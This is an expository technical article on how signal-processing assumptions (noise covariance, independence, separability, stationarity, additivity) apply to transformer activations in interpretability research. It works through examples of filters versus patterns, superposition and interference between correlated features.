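# What Signal Processing Assumptions Fail When Neural Activations Are Treated as Signal Plus Noise

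## The signal-plus-noise model and the activations it is applied to

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks rather than only their inputs and outputs. It currently focuses mainly on transformers, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To find out whether a transformer registers that a text is in French, a researcher usually records the numbers it computes, called activations, on French and English texts and looks for a difference that varies with the language. Many researchers treat these activations as an engineer treats a radio recording, with the part that varies with the language as signal and the rest as noise. Signal processing has methods for such recordings that are provably the best possible under stated conditions. Engineers can often build their equipment to meet those conditions, but nobody designed language models to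 meet them, so researchers need theory and experiments to determine whether the conditions hold.

### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes for one token at one layer. It has d entries, where d, the width, is several thousand in large models. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. An antenna also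 picks up a sum of contributions from several sources, so the comparison with signal processing is natural.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French", whose value the network represents. Its feature direction is the vector along which the activation moves when that value changes. On the linear representation hypothesis, an activation x is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

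x ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ,

where m is the number of features, the a's are their directions (here of length 1) and the s's are their values for the token at hand. Most values are zero on any one token, and k stands for the number that are active at once. Barez and colleagues themselves use "feature" more loosely, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and affects its expression, because some concepts seem to lie along curves or to take up several dimensions.

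A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data with more features than the networks had dimensions. When features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions. This is called superposition, and it forces some feature directions to overlap. Suppose an activation has two active features, so that x = s·a + t·b, where s and t are the features' values and a and b are their unit directions. A linear readout estimates a feature's value as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The simplest readout for the first feature projects x onto a, which gives s + t(a·b). This is the first feature's value plus an extra term, called interference, equal to the second feature's value multiplied by the overlap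 of the two directions. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network needs nonlinear filtering to deal with interference.

Superposition became popular as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. A neuron is a single coordinate, usually in the hidden layer of an MLP block, and a polysemantic one responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons are very common. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, in which only 5,203 of the short descriptions captured more than half of the neuron's variation. But superposition is only one way to get polysemantic neurons. If two features lie along the axes of a plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron carries one of them. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but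 the directions are still perpendicular, so a projection onto either one picks up nothing of the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlaps between feature directions, which no rotation changes, and by the requirement that some decoder can still recover the features.

Two further cases show that a polysemantic neuron is poor evidence of interference. Chan notes that a small network can multiply two numbers by using the squares of their sum and difference. Its neurons then respond to both numbers, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Training can also leave several features on one neuron by chance, because of their initialization, even when every feature could have had its own dimension, a finding Shi and colleagues credit to Lecomte and colleagues. If the features lie on perpendicular axes that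 are rotated relative to the neurons, the right change of coordinates removes the mixing completely and leaves no significant noise.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding feature directions without naming the features first. It is a small network that reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, as well as the total size of the dictionary coefficients. The second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct is called the reconstruction error.

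Other methods change activations while the model runs. Steering usually means adding a vector to change the model's behaviour. A common choice is the difference of means, which is the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. To steer a model towards refusing requests, for example, one takes its average activation on prompts it refuses, subtracts its average on prompts it answers, multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream. Ablation removes or replaces part of an activation to see what depended on it. Concept erasure alters activations so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from them.

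### The classical model

The model that signal processing brings to all this is

x = s·a + n.

A radar set, for example, sends out a pulse and then samples the voltage at its antenna many times, and x is the list of samples. The vector a is the shape an echo of the pulse would have in that list, which the operator knows because they chose the pulse. The number s is the strength of the echo, which is zero when no aircraft is there. Everything else in the samples is n, such as noise from heat in the receiver's electronics or stray signals from other radio equipment. The operator can switch the transmitter off and record n alone for as long as necessary.

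For a transformer, x is an activation, a is the direction of the one feature under study, and s is that feature's value. The noise n is the sum of all the other features' values, each multiplied by its feature's direction, plus whatever the linear description leaves out. Shi and colleagues split a linear readout into three matching terms: the signal, cross-talk from other features, and a residual. An engineer can measure noise alone by switching off the transmitter. The closest equivalent here is to collect texts without the concept, but these may differ from texts with the concept in other ways too, as English texts may differ from French ones in more than language.

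Recent work uses the model explicitly. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) treats a single neuron as a readout of one feature, disturbed by interference from other features and by a fixed noise floor that represents unmodelled variation. It ignores correlations between features to keep the mathematics manageable. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) describes the choice of the next token as a signal-to-noise problem, where the signal is the chosen token's margin over its competitors.

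### Two meanings of "noise"

In the radar set, noise is random, so two recordings of the same scene differ. A transformer's forward pass, the computation from input to output, is deterministic, so the same weights and text give the same activation each time, apart from rounding. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, but this happens after the last layer. *Readout Representation* (2025) contrasts this with the brain, where randomness enters between stimulus and response, so researchers usually work with the average response to a stimulus.

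Interpretability researchers therefore use "noise" to mean variation across inputs in features they are not currently studying. Guda states that a competing token's direction counts as noise only to the extent that variation along it narrows the chosen token's lead. The same variation can be signal for a different question. Similarly, the mother's heartbeat is the main disturbance in recordings of an unborn child's heartbeat, but it is a useful signal for other purposes.

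The two meanings call for different remedies. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) compares them in a simple linear model. It uses the term "distractor" for structured variation that carries no information about the wanted output, and contrasts this with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Well-chosen weights can cancel a distractor because it always lies along the same direction, but no weights can cancel the Gaussian noise, and the only way to reduce it is to average over many measurements. The paper's experiments on VGG16, an image classifier, suggest that the network's neurons deal largely with distractors.

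Averaging a hundred recordings of one echo reduces the random noise tenfold, but averaging a hundred runs of one prompt through a deterministic network doesn't reduce n at all, because n is the same each time. The researcher has to average over different prompts instead, and the unwanted features then fade only if they vary from prompt to prompt. If all the French prompts are recipes, the average will contain features related to cooking as well as to French.

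### Five assumptions

Four assumptions about the equation x = s·a + n matter for reading activations. Methods that change activations need a fifth assumption, which is about the network.

The noise covariance Σ is a d × d matrix that describes how much each coordinate of n varies and how the coordinates vary together. Noise is white if it is equally strong in all directions and coloured otherwise. The assumption is that Σ is known and is the same whether or not the concept is present. The best linear detector is then the matched filter, which weights the activation's coordinates in proportion to Σ⁻¹a. If the noise is also Gaussian, no curved boundary between "present" and "absent" does better than the matched filter's flat one. But researchers must estimate Σ from samples, which is hard because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries at a width of 4,096.

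Independence means that n has the same probability distribution whatever the value of s. Its main benefit is that the difference of means becomes a valid way to find the feature direction. With s equal to 1 for French texts and 0 for the others, the difference between the two average activations is a, plus the average noise on French texts, minus the average noise on the rest. Under independence the last two terms cancel and a remains. Independence also lets the variance of a readout split into a signal part and a noise part, so that their ratio has a clear meaning. It already implies that the noise covariance is the same in all conditions, but noise with the same covariance in all conditions can still depend on s. Its mean could differ between conditions, as it would if the French texts were recipes and the English ones contracts.

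Separability means that the features' values can be recovered individually from their sum. For a linear readout to do this exactly, each feature needs a set of weights that gives 1 on its own direction and 0 on all the others. Such weights exist for all features only if no feature direction is a weighted sum of the rest, which requires m to be at most d. With more features than dimensions, one has to accept errors or use a nonlinear decoder that exploits sparsity. Separability justifies studying one concept at a time and putting everything else into n.

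A language model produces a sequence of activations, one per token. Stationarity is the assumption that the average activation is the same at every position in this sequence, and that the correlation between activations at two positions depends only on how far apart the positions are. If this holds, researchers can pool tokens from all over a text to estimate one mean and one covariance. They can also set a detection threshold on short prompts and use it at the two-thousandth token of a long one.

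For additivity, let F(x) be the network's output scores as a function of the activation at some layer. The assumption is that adding a vector v with strength α gives

F(x + αv) = F(x) + α·g(v),

where g is linear and does not depend on x. Twice the strength then has twice the effect, two vectors together have the sum of their separate effects, and an effect that one measures on one prompt carries over to every other. The addition to the residual stream is itself exact. The assumption concerns the later layers, which read the altered stream and are not linear.

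### Why the model often works

Practical results partly support the signal-plus-noise model. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes (linear readouts trained on labelled examples) have succeeded across many models and concepts, and that steering along single directions changes refusal, helpfulness and style. They also list concepts that a single direction describes badly, and warn that a steering direction from one set of prompts may fail on another. Neither probing nor steering needs all the signal-plus-noise assumptions to succeed. A probe works if a plane separates activations with the concept from those without it, and noise that depends on the concept can even make them easier to separate. A steering vector can increase refusals even if the increase is not proportional to the vector's strength.

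Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested the sum-of-features model more directly. They fitted sparse sums of directions to activations and designed a score to estimate how many features were active. On artificial data, the score matched the true number up to about 20 and then levelled off. Token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network) from BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2-type models scored far lower than Gaussian data, as expected for sparse sums, and all layers of four small BERT models also looked sparse. This is decent evidence that activations are closer to sparse sums than to unstructured Gaussian data. However, the models were small even for 2023, and the score could not count the active features in a larger model if there were hundreds.

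The theoretical argument comes from high-dimensional geometry. If a is a fixed unit direction in d dimensions and b is a random one, the squared overlaps of b with a set of d perpendicular axes that includes a add up to 1. By symmetry, each squared overlap averages 1/d, so the typical overlap between a and b is 1/√d. At a width of 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

If 50 other features are also active, each with value 1 and a random direction and sign, each adds a disturbance of about 1/64 to the readout along a. Because the signs are random, the squares of the disturbances add, so the total disturbance is about √50/64 = 0.11, compared with a wanted value of 1. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) gives the general rule that k active features of similar size cause cross-talk of about √(k/d).

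The sum is also nearly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, when it has many small independent terms and none dominates. Classical methods work best with Gaussian noise, which arises here without any randomness in the network. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), which studies randomly drawn feature directions, gets the same answer for its model when it replaces the interference vectors with independent Gaussian points. If the threshold is 0.5, halfway between "absent" and "present", Gaussian interference with a standard deviation of 0.11 must be about four and a half standard deviations above zero to cause a false alarm, which happens about three times in a million.

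That figure covers a single yes-or-no decision, so someone who reads a million inactive features from the same activation should expect about three false alarms per token. Gaussian noise suits a detector that already has a known direction, but it can also make unknown directions harder to find. Deng and colleagues found that when the features greatly outnumber the dimensions, sparse sums begin to look Gaussian as a whole, and their method for measuring sparsity may then work less well.

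Feature directions in trained networks are not random, so the interference between them can be smaller or larger than the random calculation predicts. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the overlaps between strongly represented features mostly varied less than those between random vectors, especially when the features were about equally frequent. For such features, the random calculation, if anything, overestimates the interference. It greatly underestimates the interference when features that occur together overlap the target with the same sign. Fifty disturbances of 1/64 then add up to 0.78 instead of 0.11, which is large enough to be mistaken for the target feature. Svozil therefore treats √(k/d) as an average for random directions and does not guarantee that learned features will follow it.

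## Noise covariance: the direction that detects a concept and the direction that carries it

The √(k/d) rule applies to white noise, meaning interference that is equally strong in every direction. Real interference is coloured, meaning stronger in some directions, if some features vary much more than others or if feature directions cluster. Researchers then have to distinguish two directions for the same concept. The pattern, a, is the feature direction, along which the activation moves when the concept changes. The filter, w, is the best direction to project an activation onto to detect the concept. The pattern and filter have the same direction in white noise but can point in very different directions in coloured noise.

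### The matched filter

A linear readout with weights w turns x = s·a + n into s(w·a) + w·n. When s goes from 0 to 1, the readout rises by w·a, while its noise has variance wᵀΣw. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR(w) = (w·a) / √(wᵀΣw),

and the matched filter is the w that makes this as large as possible.

The easiest way to find it is to change coordinates so that the noise becomes white. Multiplying every activation by the matrix Σ^(−1/2) gives noise of variance 1 in every direction and turns the pattern into b = Σ^(−1/2)a. All weight vectors of length 1 now pick up the same amount of noise, so the best one is whichever picks up the most signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that is the one pointing along b, and its signal-to-noise ratio is the length of b. Applying the weights b to the whitened activation is the same as applying Σ^(−1/2)b to the original one, so

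w ∝ Σ⁻¹a, with SNR = √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a).

If the noise is white with variance σ², then Σ⁻¹a = a/σ² and the filter points along the pattern. The two also point the same way in coloured noise if a is an eigenvector of Σ. Having uncorrelated noise across coordinates does not guarantee this, because the filter divides each entry of a by the noise variance of its coordinate. If the variances differ, this gives more weight to coordinates with less noise.

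Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the concept moves only the first, so a = (1, 0). The noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Projecting onto a means reading only the first coordinate, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If the noise is Gaussian and the concept is present half the time, a threshold halfway between the two averages is wrong in 31% of cases.

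The concept does not affect the second coordinate, but that coordinate is a good measure of the noise in the first. The best linear estimate of the first coordinate's noise is 0.9 times the second coordinate. Subtracting that estimate reduces the noise variance to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and leaves the signal unchanged. The filter therefore points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away from a. The signal-to-noise ratio rises to 1/√0.19 = 2.29, and the error rate falls to 13%.

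| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Pattern (1, 0) | Filter (0.74, −0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the projection when the concept appears | 1 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in the projection | 1 | 0.32 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1 | 2.29 |
| Length of a unit step, in noise standard deviations | 2.29 | 3.16 |

The last row is about changing activations rather than reading them. It gives the length of a unit step after whitening, which is also the most that the step can shift any linear readout, measured in noise standard deviations. A step along the filter is the more unusual of the two because the filter lies close to (1, −1), the direction in which the noise is weakest, so ordinary inputs rarely move the activation that way.

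How much this matters depends on how one matches the two steps. If both must raise the filter's reading by as much as the concept does, the step along the filter can be shorter, and it measures 2.35 noise standard deviations against 2.29 for the step along a. The step along a is always the smallest such step in noise standard deviations, but here it is smaller by only 2%. The steps differ more in how they change the activation. The step along a changes it by (1, 0), just as the concept does. The step along the filter changes it by (0.55, −0.50), which is about half the usual change in the first coordinate plus a change of similar size in a coordinate that the concept never changes. The effect on the output depends on how later layers use that second coordinate.

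The filter's advantage also depends on knowing the noise covariance Σ. If the researcher applies the same weights, (1, −0.9), to a new kind of text in which the two coordinates have uncorrelated noise, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of cancelling it. The signal-to-noise ratio drops to 0.74, compared with 1 for the plain projection. With these weights, the filter detects the concept better than the plain projection only when the correlation is above 0.45.

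Estimation error causes similar trouble at realistic widths. A covariance estimated from 1,000 activations of width 4,096 has zero variance in at least 3,096 directions, so inverting it would give those directions infinite weight. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it, which is equivalent to assuming extra white noise. With a constant of 1, the filter in the example becomes (1, −0.45), only 24 degrees from a, and its signal-to-noise ratio is 1.60. As the constant grows, the filter's direction approaches the pattern's. Many practical detectors therefore lie between the pattern and the unregularized filter.

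### From filter to pattern: the conversion from brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. They trained linear classifiers to tell two mental states apart from many electrodes or brain-scan locations, then read the largest weights as a map of the brain areas involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) contrasts two uses of such a classifier. A brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to decode the mental state accurately, so it needs the filter, the weights that detect the state. A surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, which shows where the signal appears, and could remove the wrong tissue by trusting the filter.

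In their simplest example, one channel records the brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), so the second channel looks as important as the first although it contains no brain signal. In another example, the average activity in two conditions differs only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first channel alone. A large weight can thus mean that a channel carries the signal, helps cancel noise, or does both. The weights alone don't show which, and even their signs are unreliable.

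Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula for recovering patterns from filters:

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹.

The columns of W are the filters, and the columns of A are the corresponding patterns. Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, including the signal, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the filters' outputs. For a single filter, the formula reduces to the covariance of each coordinate with the filter's output, divided by the variance of that output.

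In the two-dimensional example, if the concept is present half the time, it adds 0.25 to the variance of the first coordinate, so Σₓ has diagonal entries 1.25 and 1 and off-diagonal entries 0.9. Multiplying Σₓ by w = (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0). The variance of the filter's output is also 0.44, and dividing by it recovers the pattern, (1, 0). This calculation can use the covariance of all the data, without first separating signal from noise, because the signal adds variance only along a. For the same reason, inverting either the data covariance or the noise covariance gives a filter in the same direction.

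The formula recovers the pattern of whatever the filter extracts, so if a supposed detector of French actually responds to recipes, the formula gives the pattern for recipes. Haufe and colleagues point out that the patterns are only as correct as the decomposition that produced the filters.

Neuroscientists still use this conversion. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of 28 people's brains while they chose between familiar and novel options. They trained logistic regressions to decode the choices and converted the weights to patterns before comparing brain regions, because raw weights can be large in regions that only help cancel correlated noise. They could also estimate the noise covariance from the 200 milliseconds before each event, but a transformer has no such resting period.

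### Which methods estimate which direction

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within each group, so it estimates the filter. Least-squares regression from activations to labels gives the same direction. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, also gives this direction if the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance in both groups and there is enough data. Support vector machines, another common choice, also optimize the separation between the groups, and the resulting direction need not be the pattern.

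The difference of means estimates the pattern without requiring Σ, which is a considerable advantage at a width of several thousand, but it does require other features to be equally common in both groups. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the first coordinate represents French and the second rises by 1 when a text is a recipe. If 80% of the French texts but only 20% of the English ones are recipes, the difference of means is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the true pattern. Applying the formula of Haufe and colleagues to a least-squares probe doesn't remove this error, because it returns exactly the difference of means. To avoid the error, the two groups need the same mix of topics. Having the same number of French and English texts is neither necessary nor sufficient.

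A sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of direction. The encoder computes each dictionary coefficient from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so each row of encoder weights acts as a filter. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction and adds the result to the reconstruction, so that direction acts as a pattern. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the two coincide only if the dictionary's directions are all perpendicular, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. They also cite work by Chanin and colleagues in which encoder directions tilt away from features that often co-occur with the target, while decoder directions do not. They therefore recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify which direction to act on.

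Answering some questions requires both directions. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn a filter and a pattern together for each concept in an image classifier. The filter shows which parts of an image contain the concept, such as sky. Moving the activation along the pattern shows how much the prediction depends on sky. They estimate how much the sky in one corner contributed to a prediction by multiplying the amount of sky the filter detects there by the effect of a change along the pattern.

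### Filters and patterns in trained networks

Kindermans and colleagues brought the distinction from brain imaging to deep networks with a method called PatternNet. Their toy example has the pattern (1, 0) and a distractor along (1, 1), and the best weights are (1, −1). This is the limit of the two-dimensional example above as the correlation approaches 1, where the filter removes the noise completely. Rotating the distractor rotates the weights, even though the pattern stays fixed. Rotating the pattern can change only the weights' length and sign.

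Popular methods at the time for visualising what a neuron had detected assumed that the signal lay along the neuron's weights. Kindermans and colleagues tested this in VGG16 by subtracting the signal estimated along a given direction from each neuron's input, then measuring how well a linear readout could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. Worse prediction meant that the direction had captured more of the signal. The weight direction captured some of the signal in the first layer, but did little better than a random direction in the higher layers. Patterns computed with the covariance formula captured far more. If the noise had been white, the weights would have pointed along the patterns, so this is good evidence that the noise entering those neurons was strongly coloured.

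In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to concept activation vectors, which are directions that represent a human-named concept inside an image classifier. Researchers usually took these directions from the weights of a linear classifier, but Pahde and colleagues used the covariance between activations and labels, which for a yes-or-no label amounts to the difference of means. They tested both methods on three datasets where they controlled the concept, for example by stamping the time onto some skin-cancer images or brightening some X-rays of hands. This let them compare the activations for the same image with and without the concept.

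In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors aligned better with the true concept direction, while the classifier's weights better separated activations with the concept from those without it. The theory predicts this trade-off. However, the alignment result is partly due to how the "true" direction was defined, because it is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept, and a difference of means estimates the average of such differences. The result does show that the classifier's weights differed enough in direction from the patterns to matter. Pahde and colleagues also found that rescaling the coordinates brought the weights closer to the true direction but did not close the gap.

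The choice of direction can change the conclusion of a sensitivity test, which measures how a network's output changes as the activation moves along a concept vector. Suppose the output in the two-dimensional example equals the second coordinate. The concept then has no effect on the output, and a test along the pattern correctly gives zero. But a test along the filter (1, −0.9) gives −0.9, which would lead a researcher to conclude that the concept strongly suppresses the output.

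Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared how useful the two directions are. They pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with every training landbird on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could label the training images correctly from the background alone. They then trained classifiers on the activations of a frozen image model, DINOv2, with a penalty for relying on the background direction, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This accuracy was about 90% when the background direction was the difference of means, and about 80% when it was the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images.

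The two-dimensional example shows why penalising the filter can fail. A classifier that is insensitive to movement along (1, −0.9) can still have the weights (0.9, 1). It satisfies the penalty, but a full change in the concept still changes its score by 0.9, so it is still using the background. If the classifier is instead insensitive to movement along (1, 0), its first weight must be zero, which removes the dependence.

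Fel and colleagues then varied the direction continuously, using a technique called continuum regression. It picks the direction v that maximises

R²(v) · V(v)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the projection onto v and the concept label, and V is the variance of that projection. At γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the result is the filter. At γ = 1 it is the difference of means. As γ grows further, the direction approaches the one in which activations vary most, whatever the concept. Worst-group accuracy was only 61% to 63% at the filter end, rose quickly, and levelled off for γ between 1 and 2 before falling again. On that plateau, the difference of means was about 1.5 points below the best direction for a nonlinear classifier and about level with it for a linear one.

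This is stronger evidence for patterns than alignment alone, because the outcome does not depend on how the true direction is defined. But the conditions were favourable. Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from pairs of images showing the same bird on both backgrounds, so almost nothing else differed between the groups. Few concepts in text allow such clean pairs. The experiment also applied a training penalty to a vision model, which differs from steering a language model.

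### Concepts without a single fixed direction

The argument for using patterns depends on a concept always moving the activation in the same direction. Suppose instead that the concept moves the activation by (1, 1) for half of all inputs and by (1, −1) for the other half. The difference of means is then (1, 0). This direction can still be used to detect the concept, because the projection onto it rises by 1 for every input. But it misdescribes how the concept changes the activation, since every actual shift is 45 degrees away from it. Balancing the data or collecting more of it cannot fix this.

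Detecting a concept is therefore less demanding than finding its pattern, which describes how the activation changes with the concept, because a detector needs only a plane that separates activations with the concept from those without it. Fel and colleagues also note that a linear readout can still detect a concept that lies along a curve, even when changing that concept takes a nonlinear intervention.

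Kindermans and colleagues found a case of this in VGG16. A single pattern per neuron captured the signal well in the convolutional layers but missed much of it in the final, fully connected ones. Their explanation is that these neurons output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, so their weights need to cancel only the distractors that occur when the input is positive. The inputs that activate a neuron can therefore have a different pattern from those that don't. Estimating one pattern for each group captured more of the signal in those layers. In a second test, they blanked out image patches in order of estimated importance and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. The two-pattern version identified the important patches best by a wide margin, while the single pattern did slightly worse than the raw weights.

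When the movement varies from input to input, a researcher can use several directions. Fel and colleagues did this for a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In their training data, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, so the classifier could rely on the drain instead of signs of the disease. They paired images with and without a drain and took the average difference as the first direction. The other directions were those along which the individual differences varied most around that average. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, both with drain labels from an automatic detector and with labels derived from a language model's ratings of SAE features.

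Drains enter the chest on different sides and at different angles, which would explain why one direction was not enough to remove the shortcut. But the pairs may also have differed in other ways, such as heart-monitor leads, and extra directions would help with those too. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the drain itself takes up several dimensions. The test set also had only 25 patients in each combination of disease and drain, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

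## Independence: whether interference from other features behaves like noise

The matched filter requires only the covariance of the noise, but independence also requires the noise to have the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. This assumption is doubtful when the noise consists mostly of other features, because features in text tend to occur together. For example, a page that mentions Christmas is more likely than most pages to mention December.

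Projecting an activation onto the unit direction of feature i gives

aᵢ·x = sᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼsⱼ, with cⱼ = aᵢ·aⱼ,

where the sum over all the other features is the interference. Training fixes the overlaps cⱼ, while the text determines the values sⱼ. Whether the sum behaves like noise therefore depends on which features overlap and which ones occur together.

### When the sum behaves like noise

The covariance between the interference and the feature's own value is

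Σⱼ cⱼ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ),

and the variance of the interference is

Σⱼ cⱼ² Var(sⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₗ cⱼcₗ Cov(sⱼ, sₗ).

If no two features are correlated, the first expression is zero and only the squared terms of the second remain. The interference is then uncorrelated with the signal, and its size follows the √(k/d) rule. Sparsity matters because only k of the m features contribute on any one token. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives this as the reason interference stays manageable on natural inputs. The paper adds that an unnatural input can activate features in combinations that never occur in the data, which can make the interference much larger.

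Correlations among the other features make the interference stronger or weaker. Suppose 50 active features each contribute a disturbance with a standard deviation of 1/64, and every pair of disturbances has correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their sum is

√(50(1 + 49ρ)) / 64.

The standard deviation of the summed interference rises from the random-sign estimate of 0.11 when the pairwise correlation ρ is 0 to 50/64 = 0.78 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 already gives 0.27. If the sum is still roughly Gaussian, a detector with its threshold at 0.5 then raises a false alarm about three times in a hundred, compared with three times in a million for uncorrelated disturbances.

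The ρ in this formula is the correlation between disturbances, which also depends on the signs of the overlaps. Two features that occur together reinforce each other's interference if they overlap the target with the same sign, and cancel it if they overlap with opposite signs. Interference is therefore worst when a group of features shares both a topic and a sign. If 50 features typical of legal contracts each have a value of 1 and overlap the direction for French by 1/64, they add 0.78 to the French reading of every contract. Shi and colleagues show that if all values lie between −1 and 1, the interference cannot exceed k times the largest overlap, a limit this example reaches with k = 50.

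### Interference that carries part of the signal

Correlations between the target and the other features can instead make interference useful. Suppose the words "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, and a network has a single dimension for both. It can store them as x = (s + t)/√2, where s is 1 if "Hong" is present and 0 otherwise, and t is defined the same way for "Kong". Each word's direction then has length 1/√2 instead of 1. Multiplying x by this same weight to read back either word gives s/2 + t/2.

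| Words in the text | Activation x | Reading for "Hong" | Reading for "Kong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "Hong" | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "Kong" | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both words are present, the reading for "Hong" is exactly right, although half of it is interference from "Kong". As long as the words always occur together, the interference equals the signal and a detector of "Hong" makes no mistakes. Assuming independence would make this readout look poor. If each word occurred independently in half of all texts, the reading would be 0.5 half the time, and the detector could not tell which word was present, so it would be wrong in a quarter of cases.

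The code fails on a text about the film *King Kong*. The reading for "Hong" is 0.5 although the word is absent, and the reading for "Kong" is half what it should be. A better decoder cannot fix this, because "Hong" alone and "Kong" alone produce the same activation.

Whether a shared direction is useful depends on how often one word occurs without the other. Let p be the probability that both occur, and q the probability that "Hong" occurs alone, which is also the probability that "Kong" does. When one word occurs alone, both readings are off by 0.5, so the expected total squared error is q. The network could instead store the words in opposite directions, as x = s − t, and set negative readings to zero. This code has no error when one word occurs alone, but both readings are zero when both words occur, so its expected total squared error is 2p. The shared direction is better when q is less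 than 2p, which means that when either word occurs, the other occurs with it more than a third of the time.

Uncorrelated features can meet that condition if they are common. Shi and colleagues cite Tom McGrath's calculation for a toy model with two independent features and one dimension. When both features were important and usually present, the best weights were close to 1/√2 each.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) looked for useful interference in real word statistics. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, excluding common function words such as prepositions. They turned each block of 20 lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which of these words occurred in it, which gave about 1.6 million training examples. The features are the words themselves,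 so they are known exactly and have the correlations of real text.

Their autoencoder multiplies each list by a matrix W to get an activation with d entries, where d is far below 10,000. It then multiplies the activation by the transpose of W to get one reading per word, adds a bias to each reading and sets negative results to zero. Each word's direction is its column of W, written wᵢ.

The theory is simplest without the last step, which sets negative results to zero. The best autoencoder then projects the data onto the d directions in which the word lists vary most. If the lists vary in no other directions, the reconstruction is exact. In that case, measured relative to the averages, the word's own term contributes a fraction ‖wᵢ‖² of its reading, and interference contributes the remaining 1 − ‖wᵢ‖². The interference is therefore proportional to the signal, as with "Hong" and "Kong".

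This solution also needs much smaller weights. The squared lengths of its word directions add up to d, the number of dimensions. A network that treats interference as noise needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about the number of words it represents. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 for this solution and up to 10,000 for the other. If 200 dimensions captured the word lists exactly, a word's own term would supply only 2% of its reading on average, and other words would supply the rest. This is a limiting case, because real word lists vary in more than 200 directions, but it does explain why a narrow activation and weight decay (a training penalty on the squared size of the weights) both favour useful interference.

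In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder with a width of 200 gave related words overlapping directions, so that verbs, proper names and sports terms formed clusters. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and came back with added weight decay. In a smaller test with 12 correlated features, the network relied on the correlations when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it stored features in opposite pairs and removed the negative interference.

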